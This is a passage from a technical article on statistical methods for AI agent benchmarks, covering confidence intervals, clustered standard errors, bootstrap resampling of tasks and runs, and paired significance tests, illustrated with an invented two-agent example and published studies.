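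A credible interval that cuts off both tails can never include 0 or 1. If an agent cannot solve a task, the interval will always miss the true rate of 0, though only slightly. An evaluator who thinks this is plausible can use the highest-density interval, the shortest range that holds 95% of the posterior. For 0 successes in 5 runs, it goes from 0 to 0.39.

### Coverage in simulated evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with known success rates to measure how often each interval contains the true rate. They drew 100 true rates from a uniform distribution and, for each rate, generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 data sets. They repeated the experiment five times. Besides the four formulas, they tested a simple bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times and bases the interval on the spread of the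 resulting averages.

The central-limit and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate much too rarely in small data sets. Even with 100 questions, the 95% central-limit interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had coverage close to 95% at every size, while the Clopper-Pearson intervals had coverage above 95%.

In an exact calculation for the same set-up, the central-limit interval covers the true rate about 50% of the time with three questions and 77% with ten. Most of the shortfall comes from perfect scores and zeros. When true rates are uniformly distributed, every score from 0 to n is equally likely, so half of all three-question data sets and 18% of ten-question data sets produce an interval with no width. A larger multiplier can't widen these intervals, because their estimated standard error is zero.

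The problem is worse for very good or very bad agents. In a study of text classifier accuracy, Anglin simulated evaluations with ten results each and a true success rate of 95%. The central-limit interval contained the true rate in 40% of simulations, and the simple bootstrap interval did in 38%. An agent with this success rate succeeds all ten times in 60% of evaluations, and the central-limit interval then has zero width at 100%, so it misses the true rate.

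Miller recommends central-limit standard errors for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that these errors work well with thousands. They don't say how many questions are enough, because that depends on the true success rate and other details that an evaluator doesn't know in advance. The Wilson formula is just as quick to calculate and performs no worse in large samples, so evaluators have little reason to look for a threshold.

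### Does the simulation favour the Bayesian method?

The simulation drew its true rates from the uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes as its prior, which favours that method. When the prior matches the distribution of true rates, a 95% credible interval has exactly 95% coverage on average at any sample size, by the definition of the posterior. The Bayesian result for independent questions is therefore a check of the software and not evidence about real evaluations. The Wilson result is more informative because its formula makes no assumption about the distribution of true rates.

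Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with true rates drawn from three other distributions, centred on 50%, 83% and 17%, while keeping the uniform prior in the analysis. With few questions, the credible intervals were now too wide, and therefore conservative, but this problem shrank with more data. The researchers also fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 data sets for each, and report similar results.

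These checks leave out success rates very close to 0 or 1. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) includes them in a separate simulation with 12 fixed success rates from 2% to 98%. Arawjo also drew small samples from large sets of real benchmark results and treated the average over the full set as the true rate. The middle columns of the table give average coverage, and the last column gives the worst coverage for any combination of success rate and sample size.

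| Interval | Simulated, 15 results | Real results, all sizes | Simulated, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central-limit | 69.1% | 90.6% | 16.6% |
| Simple bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.0% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.8% | 90.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.6% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Credible, uniform prior | 96.7% | 95.9% | 81.0% |

The credible interval has good coverage on average, but its coverage can be low when the true success rate is near 0% or 100%. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 2% and it makes ten attempts. If it succeeds once, the credible interval runs from 2.3% to 41% and just excludes the true rate. The agent succeeds at least once in 18% of such evaluations, so coverage is only 82%. The Wilson interval for one success in ten starts at 1.8% and includes the true rate.

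Very low success rates are common on hard agent benchmarks, where the agent fails many tasks in every run. Wilson is therefore the better default for a single success rate with independent results. Clopper-Pearson suits an evaluator who needs guaranteed coverage, and the Bayesian interval suits one who has real prior knowledge or wants to build a larger model.

### Comparing two models

Bowyer and colleagues ran similar simulations for the difference between two models. In the first version, the models' results were independent, as when each model answers its own set of questions. The central-limit interval again had coverage far below 95% in small data sets. Replacing the normal distribution with the t-distribution, a standard correction for small samples, improved coverage but made the intervals more than 100 percentage points wide in the smallest data sets.

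The Bayesian method came close to the target at all four sizes. It draws 2,000 values from each model's posterior, subtracts them in pairs and takes the middle 95% of the differences. Unlike a confidence interval, the method also estimates the probability that A is better, given the data and the prior, as the share of pairs in which A's value is higher.

They also looked at the odds ratio, which divides one model's odds of success (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) by the other's. The standard non-Bayesian interval for this ratio comes from Fisher's exact test. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but can be useless in small samples. With ten questions per model, it was infinitely wide in 17% of the data sets.

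In the second version, both models answered the same questions, and their results were usually correlated. The central-limit interval for paired differences also contained the true difference too rarely in small data sets. A Bayesian method that estimated the correlation along with the two success rates did much better. In further checks with fixed true rates, the two methods performed about equally when the models were equally good, but the Bayesian method was more reliable when the models' success rates differed.

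The paired simulation did not include the better non-Bayesian formulas. Arawjo tested one by Bonett and Price, which adjusts the central-limit interval for paired yes-or-no results. Its worst-case coverage was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. The central-limit approximation fails in small samples, but other non-Bayesian methods do not necessarily fail.

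### Clustered standard errors

All the formulas for a single success rate give intervals that are too narrow when results come in groups and those within a group tend to be alike. Miller's main examples are reading tests with several questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to miss several of its questions, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten passages.

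Clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, correct for this. Let s_i be the result of question i, s̄ the average over all n questions and SE₀ the ordinary standard error. The clustered version is

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

where the sum runs over all pairs of different questions in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If two results in a cluster both lie above the average or both lie below it, their product is positive and the standard error grows. If results within clusters are unrelated, positive and negative products roughly cancel out, and the ordinary standard error remains. For results scored 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to

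SE² = (1/n²) × Σ D_c²

where D_c is the sum of the deviations from s̄ in cluster c.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on two reading tests and on a set of mathematics problems that each appear in several languages.

| Evaluation | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

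The threefold increase is real, but it comes from only one of the three evaluations. The correction was largest for DROP, which has the largest clusters, with about 16 questions per passage. MGSM has ten versions of each problem, and RACE-H has between three and four questions per passage.

Repeated runs can produce even larger ratios between interval widths. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play strategic games, compared Wilson intervals with intervals that accounted for repeated trials under the same conditions. The latter were a median of 4.1 times wider for individual models and 7.6 times wider for the pooled estimate.

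When every task in an agent evaluation has the same number of runs, m, the ordinary standard error, which treats all runs as independent, is too small by at most a factor of √m. It reaches that limit when all runs of a task give the same result, because the m runs then provide no more information than one. With five runs per task, the factor cannot exceed about 2.2, and a factor of three requires at least nine runs per task.

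### Agent A's success rate

If agent A's 50 runs were independent, the interval for its success rate of 0.66 would be 0.53 to 0.79.

To cluster by task, the evaluator compares each task's number of successes with the 3.3 expected from the overall average. Five tasks have 5 successes, which puts them 1.7 above it. Two tasks have 4 and are 0.7 above it, and three have none and are 3.3 below it. The squared deviations add up to

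5 × 1.7² + 2 × 0.7² + 3 × 3.3² = 48.1

Dividing by 50² and taking the square root gives a clustered standard error of 0.139, about twice the 0.067 expected if the runs were independent. A multiplier of 1.96 then gives an interval of 0.39 to 0.93.

A simpler method gives almost the same interval. The standard error computed from A's ten task averages is 0.146, which gives an interval of 0.33 to 0.99 with the t-distribution's multiplier of 2.26. Miller also recommends using question-level averages when a model answers each question several times.

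This interval is two and a half times as wide as the one from 50 independent runs. It is consistent with A solving anywhere from a third of such tasks to nearly all of them.

### Why ten clusters are too few

The clustered formula relies on a large number of clusters, but here it estimates the spread between tasks from only ten task totals, no matter how many runs there are. Even if the task averages were normally distributed, a standard error estimated from ten of them would typically be off by about a quarter.

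The estimate also tends to be too small. The formula measures deviations from the observed average, which lies closer to the data than the true average does. This lowers the standard error by about 5% with ten equal clusters and accounts for the difference between 0.139 and 0.146. The t-distribution corrects for the uncertainty in the standard error, but only if the task averages are roughly normal. Agent A's averages are nearly all 0 or 1, so the t-interval has the same problems at the task level as the central-limit interval.

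In an extreme case, an agent would always solve 66% of the tasks in a population and never solve the rest. If an evaluator draws ten tasks and nine are solvable, the t-interval is 0.67 to 1.13, which misses the true value of 0.66. This outcome has a probability of 8%, and together with the other samples whose intervals miss 0.66, it lowers coverage to 88%. The clustered interval with the multiplier 1.96 also has 88% coverage, while a Wilson interval that counts each task as one result has 96%.

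Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered standard errors on simulated tasks whose success rates varied around an overall rate θ. They drew each task's rate from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), where a smaller d makes tasks differ more. The intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d), so agent A's value of 0.84 corresponds to a d of about 0.2. Both the ordinary and the clustered central-limit intervals had too little coverage in small data sets. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each task, a simple example of a hierarchical model, reached the target coverage at every size.

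That model again had an advantage because it matched the simulation. The result held when Bowyer and colleagues drew θ from other distributions or fixed it at 50%, 80% or 95%. But the fixed-rate checks still drew d from the distribution the analysis assumed, so they did not test the case where the evaluator is wrong about how much tasks differ.

Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered results, but Anglin has since tested one. It puts an effective sample size into the Wilson formula in place of n:

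n* = n/(1 + (m − 1) × ICC) × (1.96/t)²

The first factor is the same conversion that made agent B's 50 runs equivalent to single runs on 14 tasks. The second, where t comes from the t-distribution, reduces the count further to allow for the small number of clusters. Agent A's 50 runs count as 11.5 independent results after the first factor and 8.6 after both, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.34 to 0.88.

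| Method for agent A | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 independent runs, central-limit | 0.53 to 0.79 |
| Clustered by task, multiplier 1.96 | 0.39 to 0.93 |
| t-interval over ten task averages | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| Wilson with effective sample size | 0.34 to 0.88 |

Anglin simulated between 5 and 50 people who each wrote about 30 texts, with a true accuracy of 90%. An Agresti-Coull interval that ignored the clustering contained the true accuracy about 65% of the time. With 20 people, using the effective sample size raised this coverage to 93.0%, and adding the t-adjustment raised it to 94.7%. The adjusted Wilson interval was also approximately accurate. But the intraclass correlation was only about 0.1, so the simulation is weaker evidence for agents whose results depend mostly on the task.

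Clustered standard errors can be unreliable even with the t-distribution when clusters are few or very different from one another, according to *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022). The paper finds that the jackknife, which recalculates the estimate with one cluster left out at a time, usually does better. For a plain average with equal numbers of runs per task, the jackknife gives the same standard error as a calculation from the ten task averages, 0.146. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) reports that specialized bootstrap methods also become less reliable as the number of clusters falls.

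Tasks can also form clusters, for example when several come from the same software project. If agent A's ten tasks came from four projects, and the evaluator wanted to know how the agent would do on other projects, there would be four clusters instead of ten. The multiplier from the t-distribution would rise from 2.26 to 3.18, and the standard error would be calculated from only four numbers. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

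## Bootstrapping tasks and runs

Evaluators often report statistics that have no simple standard-error formula, such as a median or pass^5. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of almost any statistic by recalculating it on many data sets resampled from the observed results. In agent evaluations, the estimate depends heavily on whether the evaluator resamples runs, tasks or both.

### How resampling works

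An evaluator who could repeat an evaluation thousands of times would see directly how much the score varies. The bootstrap replaces these repetitions with random draws from the results already collected. For n independent results, the procedure is:

1. Draw n results at random, putting each one back before drawing the next.
2. Calculate the statistic for this resample.
3. Repeat both steps thousands of times.

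Some results appear several times in a resample and others not at all, so the statistic changes from one resample to the next. The standard deviation of the recalculated values is the bootstrap standard error, and the range that holds the middle 95% of them is the percentile interval.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, explains that the bootstrap uses the sample as a stand-in for the population. He recommends at least 10,000 resamples when accuracy matters, which makes the randomness from resampling negligible. But extra resamples can't make up for a sample that represents the population badly.

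The resampling should also imitate how the data arose. Pooling all 50 runs of each agent and resampling from the pool gives A's lead a standard error of 0.097. The formula for independent runs gives the same figure, and both are wrong for the same reason. Loy and Korobova (2021), in *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler*, illustrate the choice of what to resample with students in schools. If the schools are fixed and the students are a sample, the analyst resamples students within each school. If the schools are a sample and every student took part, the analyst resamples whole schools. If both are samples, the analyst resamples both. In an agent evaluation, tasks correspond to schools and runs to students.

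### Resampling runs within each task

The run-level bootstrap keeps the tasks fixed:

1. For each agent and each task, draw m runs with replacement from the m observed runs.
2. Average over all tasks and subtract one agent's score from the other's.
3. Repeat.

Every resample contains the same ten tasks, so the spread comes only from randomness in the runs. The resulting interval is for benchmark accuracy.

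This method came to AI evaluation through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues studied a benchmark of 26 Atari games on which most published results came from three or five training runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each and found that scores based on so few runs could rank algorithms incorrectly. They recommended computing confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples runs separately for each game. To test these intervals, they drew 10,000 small sets of runs from 200 runs of one algorithm. The percentile intervals were too narrow with three runs but had good coverage with about ten.

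The bootstrap underestimates the standard error when each task has few runs, because it measures scatter around the observed average and divides by m, the number of runs per task, instead of m − 1. This shrinks the standard error by a factor of √((m − 1)/m), which is 0.89 for five runs, 0.82 for three and 0.71 for two. With one run per task, the estimated standard error is zero. Adding tasks doesn't help, because the factor depends only on m. Hesterberg found the same problem in a British survey of welfare cheating that had only two people in each sampling group.

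The run-level bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.046 for A's lead, compared with 0.051 from the formula. Like the formula, the bootstrap gets no variance from the fourteen all-or-nothing cells, because resampling five identical results always produces the same five results.

Resampling runs can also distort statistics that depend on rare successes. Agent B's pass@5 of 70% includes two tasks that it solved in only one of five runs. Resampling the five runs of such a task leaves out its only success 33% of the time. The average pass@5 over all resamples is 63%, so the percentile interval is centred too low. Resampling whole tasks avoids this distortion.

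### Resampling whole tasks

The cluster bootstrap draws tasks and keeps all the runs of each task together. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office-work agents, uses this version because runs of the same task had an intraclass correlation of 0.48 in its pilot. The steps are:

1. Average the runs of each task.
2. Draw N tasks with replacement from the N tasks.
3. Average the drawn tasks' results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

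A resample of the ten tasks might contain task 5 three times and task 6 not at all. The interval therefore shows how much the result depends on which tasks are in the benchmark, and it applies to generalized accuracy. To compare two agents, the evaluator uses the same resampled tasks for both, which preserves the pairing.

It also includes the effect of randomness in the runs, even though the procedure never resamples them, because that randomness already affects the observed task averages.

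*AgentHPOBench* (2026) resampled tasks after a single run per agent and described its intervals as reflecting "benchmark task composition only". That description is too cautious, because the width of the intervals also includes run variance. With only one run per task, however, we can't separate the run variance from the task variance.

Task-level intervals are often wide. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) averaged three runs per task and found that GPT-5.4's score on airline tasks fell by 10 points under the paper's altered personas. The 95% interval for the fall was −7.2 to 27.8 points.

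When tasks come in families, such as several bugs from one software project, the evaluator can resample whole families instead of individual tasks. The interval then applies to new families as well as new tasks. But if the ten tasks came from four projects, only 35 different resamples would be possible, ignoring the order of the draws.

### Resampling tasks and then runs

The hierarchical bootstrap resamples at each level in turn:

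1. Draw N tasks with replacement.
2. For each drawn task, draw m of its runs with replacement. If a task appears twice, draw its runs afresh each time.
3. Average the results and repeat.

This looks more thorough than the cluster bootstrap, and its interval is also for generalized accuracy. But it counts run variance twice. Redrawing the runs adds noise to task averages that were already noisy. Apart from the narrowness caused by having few tasks, the expected variance is

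(τ² + σ²/m)/N + ((m − 1)/m) × σ²/(N·m)

The first term is the correct variance and the second is the excess. If all tasks were equally hard and had five runs each, the bootstrap variance would be 1.8 times the correct one. *Bootstrap of means under stratified sampling* (2007) derives the same double counting for large samples and calls the two-stage procedure unsuitable.

The excess is small when results depend mostly on the task. For agent B's score, it is about 7% of the variance and less than 4% of the standard error. For A's lead, it is about 17% of the variance, because pairing removes much of the task variance and run variance makes up a larger share of what remains. The bias from having only ten tasks is in the opposite direction, so the hierarchical standard error is close to the usual one.

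| What is resampled | Variation captured | Accuracy | Bootstrap SE of A's lead | Usual SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within each task | Runs | Benchmark | 0.046 | 0.051 |
| Whole tasks | Tasks and runs | Generalized | 0.106 | 0.112 |
| Tasks, then runs | Tasks, and runs twice | Generalized | 0.115 | 0.112 |

The order of the levels matters too. *GraSP* (2026), which tests a way of combining agents' skills, first draws three full passes from the three available and then draws tasks separately within each pass. This treats each pass as if it had its own sample of tasks, although every pass uses the same tasks. The procedure therefore divides task variance by 3N instead of N, which makes the interval too narrow for generalized accuracy. The interval is also too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it should not include task variance in that case. Drawing one set of tasks and using it for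 all three passes would fix the problem for generalized accuracy.

### Fifteen phone apps and 387 scenarios

The most detailed use of the hierarchical bootstrap for agents is in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a paper from Meta by D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026). It introduces DigiWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a phone by looking at the screen, tapping and typing. DigiWorld has 15 purpose-built Android apps, including email, banking and food delivery, and 387 scenarios, such as sending a sum of money to a contact. Each scenario can run with different amounts and names, user data, colour themes and starting screens. The paper calls each combination of these a configuration.

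The results therefore have four levels: apps, scenarios, configurations and runs. D'Oro and colleagues average the results within each app and then average across the 15 apps. For the interval, they keep the apps fixed and resample scenarios within each app, then each feature of the configurations, then the runs.

D'Oro and colleagues first used simulations to check intervals for a single configuration. With three runs, the central-limit interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time. They based the simulated success rates on results from about 19,500 configurations tested with three frontier models. The agent failed every run in about 68% of these configurations and succeeded in every run in about 32%. They assumed that the true rates were less extreme, so after three failures in three runs, for example, they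 drew a true rate from a beta distribution with a mean of 12.5%.

The 25% depends largely on that assumption. Under it, three new runs all end the same way about 74% of the time, and the central-limit interval then has no width and misses the true rate. But if an agent cannot complete a configuration, its true rate is 0 and an interval from 0 to 0 is correct. The real data contained hardly any mixed results, while the simulation produces them in about 26% of cases. The central-limit interval is still a bad choice for three runs, but its coverage on this benchmark could be well above 25%.

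A second simulation tested intervals for the whole suite. It had 15 apps with average success rates between 16% and 62%, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three runs per configuration. The researchers used the DigiWorld results to set the standard deviation of success rates at 25 points between scenarios within an app and 5 points between configurations within a scenario. They generated 200 data sets and added one level of resampling at a time.

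| Levels resampled | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Runs | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

Most of the uncertainty in the suite average comes from differences between scenarios. With 120 scenarios and a standard deviation of 25 points between them, the average has a standard error of 25/√120, or about 2.3 points. Randomness in the 9,720 runs contributes at most about half a point, so an interval that accounts only for that randomness is much too narrow.

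The rise from 17% to 56% is harder to interpret. The interval probably widened mainly because the procedure counted run variance several times. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) shows that, in data with several crossed factors, resampling k factors independently can multiply the variance specific to single combinations by roughly 2^k − 1. With three factors that is about seven, although the multiplier is smaller here because each factor has only three levels. D'Oro and colleagues attribute the rise to genuine uncertainty about the configurations, but a 5-point spread, averaged over 3,240 independent configurations, adds less than 0.1 points to the standard error.

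The researchers did not test a bootstrap that resamples scenarios alone. By the same arithmetic, it would have about 93% coverage, so the other two levels of resampling add little.

When scenarios differ less, the full procedure can be far too conservative. In another simulation, where the only variation came from the runs, its interval was 0.061 wide and had 100% coverage, while the run-only interval was 0.013 wide and had 86% coverage. Correcting the run-only interval for having only three runs per configuration would widen it to about 0.016, so the full interval was nearly four times as wide as necessary.

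### What the wider intervals changed

In April 2026, D'Oro and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 on DigiWorld. Claude's and Gemini's intervals for the whole suite overlapped widely, while GPT-5.4 was clearly behind. Intervals for single apps were wide despite thousands of runs.

They also estimated how much performance someone choosing between Claude and Gemini for each app might lose by relying on overconfident intervals. The expected regret for an app is the probability of choosing the worse model multiplied by the true gap between the two. If there is a 30% chance of choosing a model that is 5 points worse, the expected regret is 1.5 points. They estimated these probabilities by splitting the results in half 500 times, with one configuration per scenario, and assumed that the user deploys whichever model is significantly better according to an interval method.

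Total expected regret across the apps was 9.8 points with the central-limit intervals and 6.0 with the hierarchical bootstrap. The 3.8-point gap came entirely from three apps where only the central-limit intervals showed a significant difference.

This calculation counts no loss when a comparison is undecided. A company that needs an agent for one of those three apps still has to pick a model, and without better data it may well pick the worse one. The researchers compare the 3.8 points to the gap between neighbouring frontier models, but that gap is a difference in average scores, and 3.8 points spread over 15 apps is about 0.25 points per app. The practical benefit of the wider intervals is showing where more testing is needed before choosing a model.

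Because the apps stay fixed, the suite-level results apply to new scenarios within these 15 apps but not to other apps. D'Oro and colleagues justify this by describing the apps as a curated set, not a random sample. Fixing the apps also gives each one equal weight, so one of the 14 food-delivery scenarios counts about four times as much as one of the 58 scenarios in the largest shopping app.

A developer who wants to know how an agent will do in other apps would have to resample apps as well. As a rough approximation, if the apps' success rates were spread evenly between 16% and 62%, the differences between them would add a standard error of about 3.5 points, compared with 2.3 points from the scenarios. The estimate would also be based on only 15 clusters.

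### Few tasks make the interval too narrow

Hesterberg argues that the bootstrap percentile interval is poorly suited to small samples, contrary to the bootstrap's reputation. With few tasks, the interval is too narrow for two reasons. The standard error is too small by a factor of √((N − 1)/N), which is why resampling tasks gives a standard error of 0.106 for A's lead instead of 0.112. The interval also effectively uses a multiplier of 1.96 instead of the larger one from the t-distribution, which is 2.26 for ten tasks.

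The next table uses Hesterberg's figures to show the combined effect for normally distributed data. The last column gives the percentage to cut off at each end of the bootstrap distribution, instead of the usual 2.5%, to correct for both problems.

| Tasks | Bootstrap SE ÷ usual SE | Coverage of a 95% interval | Corrected cut-off at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.894 | 84.6% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.949 | 90.4% | 0.86% |
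| 20 | 0.975 | 92.8% | 1.59% |
| 40 | 0.987 | 94.0% | 2.03% |

These coverage figures are slightly too high, because they leave out chance differences in the shape of the bootstrap distribution. *RideWay* (2026) computes the 90% percentile intervals for its leaderboard by resampling 14 tasks. By the same calculation, such intervals are about 10% narrower than the corresponding t-intervals.

With only ten tasks, we can calculate the bootstrap distribution of A's lead exactly instead of simulating it. The percentile interval runs from 0 to 42 points, while the t-interval runs from −5 to 45. What Hesterberg calls the expanded percentile interval cuts off 0.86% of the distribution at each end and runs from −2 to 48 points. Its upper end is higher than the t-interval's because a few large leads on single tasks skew the distribution.

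The expanded interval helps only if the data vary. If an agent fails every run of every task, every resample scores zero, so every percentile of the bootstrap distribution is zero. Likewise, if the agent passes every run, every percentile is 100%.

### Adding imaginary results

In June 2026, Anglin proposed a remedy that borrows the idea behind the Agresti-Coull interval. Before resampling, the evaluator adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. For ten independent results, each resample is 12 draws from the 12 real and imaginary results. If all ten real results are failures, some resamples still contain the imaginary success, and the percentile interval runs from 0 to 25%. The Wilson interval for the same data runs from 0 to 28%.

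Anglin tested this pseudo-count bootstrap on simulated classifier results with 10 to 250 observations and true success rates between 50% and 95%. Its coverage was consistently close to or above 95%, even in the ten-observation case where the simple bootstrap's coverage was only 38%. Adding two successes and two failures instead was less reliable, and coverage sometimes fell as low as 25% when the sample was small and the true rate was high.

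For clustered data, Anglin adds one imaginary cluster containing a success and a failure, then resamples either whole clusters (the cluster bootstrap) or both clusters and the observations inside them (the hierarchical bootstrap). In the simulation with 20 people and about 30 texts each, coverage was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap. When each person wrote only about three texts, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was close to 95%, and the hierarchical bootstrap was too conservative.

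Double counting can explain this pattern. With 30 texts per person, the extra variance is modest and roughly offsets the cluster bootstrap's overly narrow intervals. With three texts, each person's average is much noisier, and counting that noise twice makes the interval too wide. The hierarchical version's good result therefore depends on two errors cancelling out, which may not happen in an agent evaluation with a different balance of task and run variance.

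The imaginary cluster is also too weak for agents whose results depend mostly on the task. Suppose an agent fails all five runs of all ten tasks. The imaginary cluster adds one success and one failure to the 50 real failures, and the cluster version gives an interval from 0 to only 6.5%. Yet if an agent can solve 20% of the tasks in the population and always fails the rest, there is an 11% chance that all ten sampled tasks are ones it cannot solve.

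A better adaptation for such data would add two imaginary tasks, one solved in every run and one failed in every run, and then resample whole tasks. The interval for the failing agent would again be 0 to 25%. When all runs of each task have the same result, this method is equivalent to the version for independent results, so Anglin's coverage figures for that version apply. Nobody appears to have tested the method on tasks with mixed results.

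## Testing whether agents differ

Two agents' scores can differ significantly even when the intervals shown around them on a leaderboard overlap, though many readers assume otherwise. Suppose two agents attempt separate sets of tasks and score 0.60 and 0.75, each with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.10. The intervals, 0.50 to 0.70 and 0.65 to 0.85, overlap because the scores are less than 0.20 apart. But the two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the margin for the difference is only √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.14. The difference is 0.15 ± 0.14, which excludes zero, with a p-value of about 0.04.

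The guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists the belief that overlapping confidence intervals rule out a significant difference as a common misreading. It also gives two rules for independent estimates. If the 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level. If one interval contains the other agent's score, the difference is not significant. If the intervals overlap but neither contains the other agent's score, the difference has to be tested directly. The second rule fails when both agents attempt the same tasks, because their errors are then usually correlated and the estimate of the difference can be much more precise than either score.

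### What pairing saves

Miller gives a formula for how much variance a paired, task-by-task comparison saves:

Var(paired difference) = Var(unpaired difference) − 2 × Cov(x_A, x_B)/N

Here x_A and x_B are the two agents' true success rates on a task, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when both agents tend to do worse on the same tasks. Randomness in the runs doesn't affect the covariance, because it is independent between the two agents.

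In the invented example, the unpaired variance of A's lead is 0.146² + 0.140² = 0.0410. The covariance of the two agents' success rates across the ten tasks is 0.143, so pairing removes 2 × 0.143/10 = 0.0285 and leaves 0.0124. The standard error falls from 0.202 to 0.112. Without pairing, an evaluator would need about 33 tasks for each agent instead of ten to get the same precision.

When the two agents' scores are equally variable, the share of variance saved equals the correlation between the scores. Miller reports a saving of one third in his example with a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives one half. Because of this error, his sample-size example overstates the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference, giving 969 instead of 727.

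Wang measured how much pairing reduces variance on real benchmarks by comparing all pairs of models with similar scores. With one run per task, the variance of a paired difference was usually about the same as the variance of a single model's score, p(1 − p)/N. Readers can use this to check a gap quickly when a leaderboard doesn't publish task-level results. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the difference between two agents that score about 79% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a gap of less than 3.6 points is not significant. The rule is empirical, and Wang notes exceptions.

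Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful, because run-to-run variance is a larger share of the variance that remains. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Either pairing or averaging over many answers per question lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

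A paired comparison requires the agents to face the same tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which one agent would have received a modified copy of each software project and the other the original. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid because the tasks differed even though their labels matched. Differences in time limits, tool permissions or graders cause the same problem.

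### Five p-values for one lead

The significance of A's 20-point lead depends on the test:

| Test | Unit of evidence | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Two proportions, 33/50 and 23/50 | Run | 0.04 |
| Unpaired t-test | Task average of each agent | 0.34 |
| Paired t-test | A's lead on a task | 0.11 |
| Sign-flip test | A's lead on a task | 0.19 |
| Shuffling runs within tasks | Run, with tasks held fixed | 0.003 |

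The test of two proportions treats each agent's 50 runs as independent. It therefore counts A's eight extra successes on tasks 5 and 6 as eight separate pieces of evidence, although they come from only two tasks. The unpaired t-test avoids this mistake but treats the agents as if they had attempted different tasks.

The paired t-test divides the average lead by its standard error, which gives t = 0.200/0.112 = 1.79. With ten tasks, the p-value is 0.11, consistent with the earlier interval of −5 to 45 points, which includes zero. The test assumes that the average of ten leads would follow a normal distribution if the evaluation were repeated many times. That is doubtful here, because half of the leads are zero and two are much larger than the rest.

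The sign-flip test doesn't require the score differences to be normally distributed. If the agents are equally good, a lead of 80 points for A on some task could just as easily have been a lead of 80 points for B. The evaluator therefore keeps the size of each lead, tries every combination of signs and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

Five of the ten leads are zero, so flipping their signs changes nothing. The others, in successes out of five, are 1, 4, 4, 2 and −1, which total 10. Their signs can be arranged in 2⁵ = 32 ways. If all five leads favoured A, the total would be 12. From there, flipping one of the two leads of size 1 gives 10, and any other change gives less. Three arrangements reach 10 or more, and by symmetry three reach −10 or less, so the p-value is 6/32 = 0.19.

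This p-value is exact if the two agents have the same success rate on every task. It is only approximate if they are equal on average but have different strengths. For example, A may be slightly better on many tasks and B much better on a few, so the leads are not symmetric around zero.

For a claim about these ten tasks alone, the evaluator can shuffle runs instead of signs. This means pooling the two agents' ten runs on each task and randomly reassigning five to each agent. By exact calculation, a lead at least as large as A's would arise in about 0.3% of such reassignments if the agents had equal success rates on every task. This figure is safer than the earlier p-value of 0.0001, which relied on a standard error that was probably too small. Both methods indicate that the agents differ on these tasks, but neither of the paired tests establishes that A is better on tasks like them.

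Jarmak's monograph reports a real case with even fewer tasks. In a single pass over five coding tasks, one configuration led another by an average of 0.054, all of it due to a lead of 0.300 on one task. Jarmak then ran each configuration three times. The average lead fell to 0.0035, and the t-statistic was 2.41, below the 2.776 needed for significance with five tasks. On the task that had produced the original lead, both configurations scored 0.800 in every run.

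### One run per task and McNemar's test

If each agent runs once on each task and either passes or fails, A's lead on a task can only be 1, 0 or −1. The sign-flip test is then the exact version of McNemar's test (1947). Tasks that both agents solve or both fail don't affect the p-value. Suppose only A solves b of the tasks and only B solves c. If the agents are equally good, each of these b + c tasks is like a fair coin toss, so the p-value comes from the binomial distribution with a probability of one half.

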